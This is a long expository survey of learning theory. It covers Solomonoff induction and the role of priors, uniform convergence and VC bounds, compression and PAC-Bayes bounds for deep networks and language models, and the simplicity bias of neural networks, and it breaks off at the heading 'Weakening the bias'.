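Suppose there are only two hypotheses. A predicts 1 at every step, and B predicts 1 for the first 100 steps and 0 from then on. Both assign probability 1 to the first 100 ones, so observing them leaves their prior weights unchanged. The table shows what two learners with opposite priors predict for step 101.

| Prior weights of A and B | Probability of a 1 at step 101 | Log loss if a 1 arrives | Log loss if a 0 arrives |
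|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |

Bit 101 eliminates one of the hypotheses, and from then on the two learners agree completely. Both satisfy the convergence theorem, and each loss in the table equals the regret bound. Their earlier track records are also identical, since both predicted each of the first hundred bits with certainty. The learners differ only in their priors, so only the prior can explain why one expects bit 101 to be a 1 and the other a 0.

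The problem remains with a longer list of hypotheses. Suppose a learner's list has a hypothesis $B_n$ for every possible switching point $n$, with initial weight $2^{-(n+1)}$, and A has initial weight 1/2. After a hundred ones, this learner predicts a 0 at step 101 with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Suppose a second learner starts with weight 0.9 on $B_{100}$ and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other hypotheses in the same proportions as the first. After the same hundred ones, it predicts a 0 with a probability of about 0.95, although it has the same list and the same guarantee of convergence.

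### Program length as a prior

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider Occam's razor too vague to use formally without a universal measure of simplicity. The usual candidate is Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings can't be compressed much. There are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one in $2^k$ of the strings of $n$ bits can be printed by a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. For $k = 10$, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

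Solomonoff's prior is the probability that a universal computer $U$, which can run any program, prints a sequence beginning with $x$ when its input comes from tosses of a fair coin:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that makes $U$ print a sequence beginning with $x$, except programs that extend a shorter one that already does so. Each program contributes its probability, $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length, so each additional bit halves the contribution. Since no program in the sum is the beginning of another, the total cannot exceed 1, by Kraft's inequality. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates the inequality with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

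Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for the two possible next bits may sum to less than 1. Apart from this, $M$ is a Bayesian mixture over a list that includes every computable probability distribution. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, quote a standard bound on its errors. If a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the data, the expected sum of squared differences between the predictions of $M$ and those of $\mu$, over infinitely many steps, is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a distribution that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

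### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the programming language. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x .$$

The constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. For very long strings it is a negligible share of the total. But Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference between its complexities on the two machines can be as large as we like.

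Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers how to predict the next digit after ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language, named after Goodman's predicate "grue", the program that switches to ones is shorter. The prior based on the ordinary language therefore favours another zero, while the prior based on the gruesome language can favour a one.

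A small change in program length can reverse a prediction in this way. If A and B each had a single program, odds of nine to one would correspond to a length difference of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. The constant in the invariance theorem can easily exceed that. A constant of 100 bits would allow the weight of a single program to change by a factor of $2^{100}$. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Marcus Hutter, a leading advocate of the theory, calls formally identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

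Advocates reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Neth grants that, by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors converge with probability 1. But this convergence gives no reason to expect a zero rather than a one after ten zeros.

### Coverage and simplicity

Sterkenburg argues that the convergence does not depend on simplicity either. The proof requires the mixture to dominate each hypothesis, meaning that $\xi(x) \ge w(i)\mu_i(x)$, and any weight $w(i)$ above zero is enough. If we reversed the order of the weights on the first billion hypotheses, so that the one with the smallest weight got the largest, the convergence theorem would still hold because every weight would still be positive.

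He adds that the connection between probability and short programs depends on how we choose to write the prior down. Feeding suitable machines the tosses of a biased coin defines the same class of priors. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten ones has probability 0.35, while the much shorter program 00 has probability 0.01.

No prior on an infinite list of hypotheses can favour complex ones throughout. At most a thousand hypotheses can have weights of 1/1,000 or more, so any hypothesis more complex than all of those must have a smaller weight. But this constrains only the far end of the list, and the weights can still rank any finite set of hypotheses, such as A and B, in any order. The regret bound is smaller for a hypothesis with a larger weight, so favouring simple hypotheses helps a learner early on if the data come from a simple source, and hurts it if they come from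 a source that its prior ranks low.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a computer can generate a binary sequence that defeats it. At each step, the computer runs the predictor and makes the next digit 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while the hypothesis that describes the sequence has no loss.

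Laplace's rule, which predicts a 1 with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ trials, is a simple example of a predictor that the construction defeats. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1/3, so the next bit is 1, which brings it back to 1/2. The construction therefore produces the obvious pattern 010101..., while the rule's predictions approach 1/2 and never improve.

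A mixture over all computable distributions escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not itself computable. Solomonoff's prior comes closer to being computable, since a computer that runs more and more programs for longer and longer can approach its values $M(x)$ from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and its estimates can move up or down, so the user never knows how close they are. To make a prediction, the user has to stop the computation at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

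### Neth's dilemma

Advocates of Solomonoff's theory reply that priors based on different universal machines converge, and that computable predictors can approximate these uncomputable priors. Neth argues that the two replies are incompatible. Different Solomonoff priors converge because they give probability zero to exactly the same events. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may do so for different sequences, and may then disagree for ever.

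For example, suppose one computable learner divides its weight equally between "fair coin" and "alternate, starting with 0", and another divides it equally between "fair coin" and "always 1". On the data 010101..., the first learner's probability for each correct next bit approaches 1. The second gives "always 1" zero weight after the first 0 and from then on predicts every bit with probability 1/2. The first learner initially gave this sequence a probability of one half, so it gave permanent disagreement with the second learner the same probability.

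We could require all approximations to agree about which sequences are impossible. Neth replies that this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which is what the theory was meant to avoid. An advocate might instead say that the approximations are only tools for calculating what the true, uncomputable prior implies. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have such a prior.

The dilemma does not show that practical approximations usually disagree. If two of them give positive weight to the hypothesis that generates the data, both will converge to its predictions. But they then share an assumption about which hypotheses are possible, like any other pair of Bayesian learners.

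We also cannot infer what a learner will predict from the fact that it approximates Solomonoff induction, because, as Sterkenburg notes, any computable predictor counts as such an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limits on that machine's running time.

### The case for using the theory on neural networks

Some researchers use Kolmogorov complexity without a universal predictor. Goldblum and colleagues apply it to the no-free-lunch theorem. They prove that if the labels in a large dataset are random, then with high probability no classifier with a description much shorter than the list of labels can do appreciably better than guessing, even on that dataset. They also show that real labels can be compressed. A classifier that gives probability $p(y|x)$ to the correct label $y$ lets us store that label in about $-\log_2 p(y|x)$ bits, though we must also store a description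 of the classifier once. Using trained networks in this way, they compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 to well below the $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits per label that random labels would need.

They also use the Solomonoff prior in a bound on a classifier's true error, as does Wilson. The choice of machine matters less there, because the bound holds for any prior fixed in advance and an unsuitable prior only loosens it. The size of a network's compressed file gives an upper limit on its complexity. But the error bound applies to a network that is already trained, and does not explain why training produced a compressible one.

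Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) come closer to explaining this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They report that networks with random weights compute a function $f$ with probability roughly proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, using a computable stand-in for $K$, and suggest exploring links to the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the measurement interesting but sees no gain in treating this distribution as a proxy for a universal prior. He thinks it identifies one particular bias, and that researchers still have to find out which data suit that bias.

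Wan and Mei make the much stronger claim that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. In their proof, they construct programs that contain a compressed text and a random seed, and they treat the trained weights as part of the universal machine. This uses the freedom that Sterkenburg describes. Once the network is built into the machine, the short programs are those that produce text to which the network already assigns high probability, so the result does not explain why the network assigns that text high probability.

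Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend simplicity on more modest grounds. They accept that no theorem makes simple hypotheses more credible, but recommend starting with them because this keeps the search small when a learner knows little about the problem, and because complexity has a natural starting point at zero. They also don't regard dependence on the language as a defect, since what a learner can feasibly learn also depends on how it represents hypotheses. For example, finding an OR of a few ANDs that fits the data can be NP-complete, which is believed to mean that no fast method exists, while an AND of short ORs that fits the same data is easy to find. They consider the main open question to be why the data that people care about are so simple.

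This defence does not depend on a convergence guarantee, and neither does the best evidence that a network's prior affects how it generalises. When Mingard and colleagues weakened a network's preference for simple functions without reducing the set of functions it could express, the network made more errors on simple targets.

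## Bounds that tie training error to true error

A universally consistent learner's error approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows, but consistency gives no guarantee at any particular sample size. Uniform convergence provides one by bounding the gap between training error and true error for all predictors in a class at once. It was theorists' standard explanation of why learners generalise until large neural networks turned out to generalise well without meeting its conditions.

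### From one predictor to a finite class

Suppose someone fixes a predictor $h$ in advance and then checks it on $n$ i.i.d. examples. Its error on this sample, $L_S(h)$, is the average of $n$ independent results, each 0 (right) or 1 (wrong), and the expected value of that average is the true error $L_D(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average falls well below its expected value:

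$$\Pr\big[L_D(h) \ge L_S(h) + t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the chance that true error exceeds sample error by five percentage points or more is at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%.

The inequality does not apply to a predictor that a learner picks because it fits those same examples. If 1,024 people label ten images "cat" or "dog" by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all ten right. A learner that selects this person has zero training error, but the person will still mislabel half of new images on average.

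To allow for selection, we use the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. In a class $H$ of $N$ predictors, the chance that any of them has a true error $t$ or more above its training error is therefore at most $N e^{-2nt^2}$. If we set this equal to $\delta$ and solve for $t$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

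$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The same argument applied in both directions, with $2N$ in place of $N$, gives uniform convergence. Because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, the square root grows slowly with the size of the class. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.04 for a single predictor, 0.07 for a thousand and 0.09 for a million.

### What the bound leaves open

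A conjunction over 20 bits requires each bit to be 1, requires it to be 0 or ignores it, so there are $3^{20}$ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. With 1,000 examples, the square-root term in the bound is 0.11. If several conjunctions fit all the examples, we can be 95% confident that each has a true error of at most 11%. Any two of them then disagree on at most 22% of new cases, since one of the two is wrong wherever they disagree.

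This bound restricts a learner's short-run behaviour more than convergence in the limit does, because the data have probably eliminated every conjunction with a true error above 0.11. But the bound is the same for all the remaining conjunctions, so we cannot use it to predict how a learner that returns the shortest one and a learner that returns the longest will label a case on which they disagree. The bound also depends on the restriction to conjunctions, since some other functions that fit the same 1,000 examples are wrong on nearly every new case.

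### Infinite classes and the VC theorem

The rule "predict 1 if $x$ is at least $c$" has infinitely many versions, one for each $c$, so the finite bound does not apply. Yet these rules can label any $n$ points in at most $n+1$ ways, because the labelling depends only on how many points lie below $c$. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to use the number of labellings in the bound in place of $N$, the number of rules.

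The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number $d$ of points that the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. For the threshold rules it is 1, since no threshold labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3. If the dimension is $d$, the number of labellings of $n$ points grows no faster than roughly $n^d$, and the gap between true and training error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d \ln n / n}$. According to the VC theorem, a class of yes-or-no classifiers has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

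Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that VC dimension is a property of the class, not of the functions in it. The class of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has infinite VC dimension even though it has only one parameter, while a class of ten very intricate functions has a low VC dimension. The theorem therefore gives a reason to choose a small class, but not to prefer a simple function within it.

A class can also be too small to contain any good predictor. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation addresses this by using a series of growing classes, such as polynomials of increasing degree. The learner divides the failure probability $\delta$ among the classes, adds each function's training error to its class's bound on the gap between training and true error, and returns the function with the lowest sum. Suppose the best straight line mislabels 8% of the training data and has a bound of 5 percentage points,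 while the best fifth-degree curve mislabels 3% and has a bound of 12. The learner returns the line because its sum is 13%, compared with 15% for the curve. The bound explains this choice because the learner uses it to choose, whereas gradient descent on a neural network does not compute such a bound.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of training images with random ones and trained ordinary deep networks on them. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that the networks reached almost zero training error, although there was no pattern to learn. With ten equally common classes, such a network is wrong about 90% of the time on new images, so its generalisation gap is about 0.9. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks had low error on both the training images and new ones.

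Even if training reaches only a few of the functions that a network can express, these few form a class with too much capacity for the classical explanation to hold. A learner confined to a low-capacity class could not have fitted the random labels, and its 90% true error would have shown up as training error. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples has to cover both experiments, so it must be at least 0.9 even for the network with the correct labels, where the actual gap is small.

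Zhang and colleagues also turned off three standard techniques against overfitting: penalising large weights, randomly disabling units during training, and adding altered copies of the images. The networks did slightly worse on new images but still generalised well. With the techniques on, most networks could still fit random labels. Explicitly trading fit for simplicity, as structural risk minimisation does, therefore could not be the main reason the networks generalised either.

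Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the problem in 2018 to kernel machines, which are linear models applied to a fixed transformation of the inputs. The core of their argument is that if label noise gives even the best possible predictor a true error of $q$, a learner that interpolates has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least $q$. The gap between the two is therefore at least $q$, however much data the learner has. For instance, when 10% of labels are wrong, a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example has a gap that approaches 0.18 as the data grows.

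Sterkenburg and colleagues show that the gap never shrinks to zero for such learners, so uniform convergence cannot explain their success. They also conclude that bounds on the gap are vacuous, which is too strong if "vacuous" means uninformative. With $q = 0.1$, a bound of 0.12 on the gap would still show that the predictor is nearly as good as possible.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to describe the effect of class size with a U-shaped curve. As the class grows, error on new data falls while the learner picks up real patterns, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that for neural networks, decision trees and ensembles, error then falls a second time, a pattern called double descent. Error peaks near the size at which the learner can just fit the training data perfectly, and in still larger classes it sometimes drops below its earlier minimum.

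Wilson traces the pattern to papers on simpler models from 1989 onwards, and reproduces it with both a linear model and a deep network. Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that measuring capacity by the effective number of parameters removes the second descent for several of the learners in the 2019 paper, though they did not examine deep networks.

Double descent contradicts the textbook curve but not the VC theorem, which is about when a learner has a guarantee that holds for every distribution. A learner without that guarantee may still do well on the distributions it is used on. Past the peak, error on new data depends on which of the many perfect fits to the training data the learner returns, and the size of the class does not determine which one it returns.

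### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

Uniform convergence might explain generalisation better if it were applied only to the functions that gradient descent returns on the given distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined bounds of this kind that depend on the size of the trained weights. They trained five-layer networks on $n$ examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied $n$. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8. Training updated the weights after each example; the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

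They then built a problem in which every such bound must fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$), and a very large number $D$ of noise coordinates, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example. The classifier outputs the sum of a signal part and a noise part, and is correct when this sum has the same sign as $y$.

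With their settings, the signal part always contributes 4 in the correct direction. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32 in the same direction, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise part is random, with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With a thousand noise coordinates per training example, this is about 1, so the noise almost never outweighs the signal. The classifier therefore has zero training error and a true error close to zero.

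Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the output to about $4 - 32 = -28$ in the correct direction, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Since the noise is symmetric, the altered dataset is exactly as probable as the original. Uniform convergence can exclude a small share $\delta$ of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same datasets for every function. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, some dataset and its altered version both remain. The classifier trained on the first has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the second, so no uniform bound can be much below 1. This holds even though the class contains only functions that the learner returns, all with tiny true error.

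Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. The network had low error on fresh points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it misclassified all the moved points.

The result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far true error can be above or below training error. In the example, the classifier's error on the altered dataset is far above its true error, which is harmless because the classifier does better on new data. The result therefore does not apply to a purely one-sided bound, which limits only how far true error can exceed training error, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make existing techniques one-sided. They also do not rule out that uniform convergence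 works for networks trained with an explicit penalty on the weights. They conjecture, but do not prove, that ordinary networks combine a simple overall pattern with tiny irregularities around the training points.

The construction is also consistent with the VC theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

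### Weighting functions by a prior

The union bound above divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $N$ functions. We can also divide it unequally. Choose a prior $P$ before seeing the data, and allow each function a failure probability of $P(h)\delta$, so that the total is at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = P(h)\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ at once,

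$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

An equal prior over $N$ functions returns the earlier bound.

A compression bound uses the prior $P(h) = 2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of a file that stores the function. The square root becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the gap between training and true error is about 0.06 for a model that compresses to 10,000 bits and was trained on a million examples. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits without compression. If it was trained on 50,000 examples, the bound is about 15, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. We would have to compress the network almost 900-fold, to about 36,000 bits (4.5 kilobytes), to lower the bound to 0.5.

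Unlike the VC bound, this bound can be smaller for correct labels than for random ones. A file that reproduces $n$ random yes-or-no labels generally needs about $n$ bits. With $K = n$, the square root is at least $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}$, or about 0.59, which is above the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. A network that fits correct labels may have a far shorter file, and therefore a far smaller bound.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to a learner that draws its predictor at random from a distribution $Q$. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$, which measures how much $Q$ concentrates on functions that have little weight under $P$. If many functions do equally well, $Q$ can spread over all of them, and the divergence then depends on their combined weight under $P$ instead of the weight of a single function.

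In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method on MNIST to obtain the first non-vacuous bound (one better than random guessing) for a deep network. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the true error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the log loss of that prediction. The first non-vacuous bounds for these models, by Lotfi and colleagues in 2024, treated whole documents as the independent examples. The models have hundreds of times more parameters than there are training documents, so this required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. Later work therefore treats each token as a data point and considers how the loss would vary if that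 token were redrawn given the same preceding text.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) improved the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. They used versions of Pythia models, with up to several billion parameters, that were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In their worked example with 3 bits per parameter, the gap between training and true loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. The bound thus guarantees that a slightly modified, compressed version of the model is on average no more uncertain than a uniform choice among about 45 tokens, compared with about 7 on the training data and 50,000 for random guessing.

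*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports weaker figures for two other models. The table gives all three results in bits per token. Only comparisons within a row are exact, because the rows cover different models and methods.

| Source and model | Measured loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, worked example | about 2.9 | about 5.5 | about 15.6 |
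| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The last two bounds used a sample of 200,000. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 20.11 bits, worse than random guessing.

Fine-tuning allows much tighter bounds, because one can treat the original model as given and compress only the change to its weights. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a large update without restrictions, then trained a tiny update to imitate its results and rounded each number in the tiny update to one of five values. The final update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the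 large one and kept 84–97% of the large one's accuracy.

The resulting guarantees were 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. They apply to new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. They also hold only if the original model is independent of the training problems, which it would not be if its earlier training data had included them.

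Held-out data usually work better than compression bounds for practical certification, so the case for compression bounds rests on what they explain about generalisation. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed predictor has no complexity term, so with 10,000 held-out images, true error exceeds test error by at most 0.012 at 95% confidence. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

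### Do compression bounds explain deep learning?

Wilson argues that these bounds explain the supposed mysteries of deep learning, so understanding it never required rethinking generalisation. Theorists have known the bounds for decades. They apply even to networks that can fit pure noise, because they depend on the function the network learns rather than on every function it could express. They can also become tighter as networks grow, because larger networks often compress better after training.

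One objection is that a bound proved for a compressed network may not hold for the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises this about a 2024 bound for LLaMA2, a large language model, which holds for a version with 2-bit weights. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. That makes the bounds relevant to the originals but does not extend the guarantee to them. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting all the noise weights gives a classifier with few parameters, a small bound and low error, but no uniform bound extends to the classifier that gradient descent produced.

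Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the bounds are tight only if some function that fits the data is compressible under the chosen prior, and whether one exists depends on the learning problem. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) make this precise by proving that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over levels of training error. Even completely different sets of predictors have the same best guarantee if this distribution is the same.

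They calculate that certifying an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with one common bound requires a prior that gives a total weight above $5.3 \times 10^{-12}$ to predictors with at most 1.65% training error. A prior that labels each MNIST image at random gives such predictors a weight below $10^{-50000}$. Even a prior that somehow sorts the images into 20 correct clusters and then labels the clusters at random gives them only about $10^{-20}$, so the prior must already favour good predictors.

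Many researchers obtain such a prior by training a network on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that the resulting guarantee mostly confirms that this first network generalises. In 13 of the 14 published cases they re-examined, using the rest of the data as an ordinary test set would have given a better guarantee. They grant that the 2022 CIFAR-10 bound used a prior fixed in advance, but credit its success to the idea that good networks are compressible, not to PAC-Bayes theory.

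Wilson is right that compression bounds explain something. There are few short files, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a million examples by luck while being wrong about most new ones. Given that training produced a function with a short file and a low training error, this is a good explanation of why its true error is close to its training error. The explanation rightly doesn't cover a network that memorises random labels, since that network has no short file and its true error is far above its training error.

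But the bound assumes we already have the short file, and would be the same if someone had found those weights by accident. It is also the same for any two functions with equal training error and file size, even if they label new images very differently. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives evidence that trained language models have low complexity but does not explain why. To explain that, we have to look at how training arrives at one function instead of another, starting with how many weight settings compute each function.

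## How a network's parameters favour simple functions

Training adjusts a network's weights, but how the network labels new inputs depends only on the function those weights compute. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting to its function. Many settings compute the same function, and usually some functions come from a large share of all settings while others come from almost none. Even picking weights at random would therefore produce some functions far more often than others.

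A single unit with two input bits is small enough to check by hand. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them compute the function that is always 0, and four compute the one that is always 1. The other eleven settings each compute a different function. No setting computes the remaining three of the sixteen functions of two bits, which include "exactly one bit is 1". A setting chosen uniformly at random therefore gives a constant function 59% of the time, although only two of the sixteen functions are constant.

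### Ten billion random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) made the same kind of count for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$), and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion weight settings at random and recorded which function each one computed.

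If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about $10^{-19}$. In fact some functions turned up again and again. The $r$-th most common one had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable parameters. By this formula the most common function takes 1.1% of the probability and the thousand most common take about 8%. With equal shares, a thousand functions would have about $3 \times 10^{-36}$ between them. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. Ten billion draws can only reveal functions with probabilities down to about $10^{-10}$, however, so most of the estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude is extrapolation.

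### Scoring a function's simplicity

The common functions were simple ones. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, with the inputs in numerical order. "First bit" becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and "last bit" becomes 010101... Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they used a stand-in that derives from a compression method Lempel and Ziv published in 1976. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came before. The string 010101... has three words: 0, then 1, then all the rest, which only repeats the beginning. If $N_w(x)$ is the number of words in a string $x$ of length $n$, and $x^R$ is the string reversed, the Lempel-Ziv complexity is

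$$K_{LZ}(x) = \begin{cases} \log_2 n & \text{if } x \text{ is all zeros or all ones,} \\ \log_2 n \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big[N_w(x) + N_w(x^R)\big] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $n = 128$, a constant function scores 7, and "first bit" and "last bit" both score 21. Constant strings need their own rule because the word count would give them 14, but a program that prints one only has to specify its length, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Averaging the word counts from both directions makes the scale finer.

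The measure is crude for short strings. A random $n$-bit string often scores well above $n$, although writing it out takes only $n$ bits. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) therefore rescales the scores to lie between 0 and $n$. The result does not depend on this measure, since Valle Pérez and colleagues saw similar patterns with others, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

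### Why a common function has to be simple

In the experiment, every function with a high probability had a low complexity, as a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018 predicts:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. When $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

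A counting argument shows why each complex function takes up only a small share of a network's weight settings. At most 1,024 functions can each take up 1/1,024 or more of the settings, so ten bits are enough to pick out any one of them once we know the map from weights to functions. That map has a short description: put the weights into the architecture and evaluate the result on every input. Adding ten bits to this description gives a short description of any function with that large a share. A complex function has no short description, so its share must be smaller.

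This gives only an upper limit, so a simple function can also be rare, as "exactly one bit is 1" is in the single unit. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) treats having many simple but improbable outputs as typical of maps with a simplicity bias. The argument also does not prove that a map favours some functions over others, because a map that gave every function the same tiny share would satisfy the bound too. Researchers therefore have to establish the bias by sampling.

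### Splitting the network from the data

Mingard and colleagues used this kind of count to predict what trained networks learn. They treat $P(f)$, the probability that random weights compute $f$, as a Bayesian prior, and write $P(f \mid S)$ for the probability of $f$ after updating on the training data $S$. If the learner must fit every label, the likelihood is 1 when $f$ matches them all and 0 otherwise. Updating therefore rules out every function that gets a label wrong and divides the prior probability of each remaining function by $P(S)$, the probability that a random network has zero training error.

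If $f$ is wrong on a share $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs, it survives $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. Averaged over training sets of that size, this gives

$$\langle P(f \mid S)\rangle_m \approx \frac{P(f)\,\big(1-\epsilon(f)\big)^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m} .$$

For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all of 32 examples about 3.4% of the time and all of 64 examples about 0.12% of the time. The learner would return it as often as the true function if its prior probability were about 30 times the true function's with 32 examples, or about 850 times with 64.

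The prior depends on the network, while the likelihood depends on the target and the amount of data, so Mingard and colleagues could estimate them separately. They grouped functions by complexity and estimated each group's prior probability from 100 million random networks. To predict how complex the learned functions would be, they multiplied this probability by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions in the group. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points with a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The variant favours examples that the network has recently misclassified. For three targets and several training-set sizes, the complexities of the learned functions followed the prediction closely.

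The prediction used no information about the optimiser, so the prior explains a good deal here. But the prediction covers only the learned function's complexity, not how it labels new inputs.

### Weakening the bias

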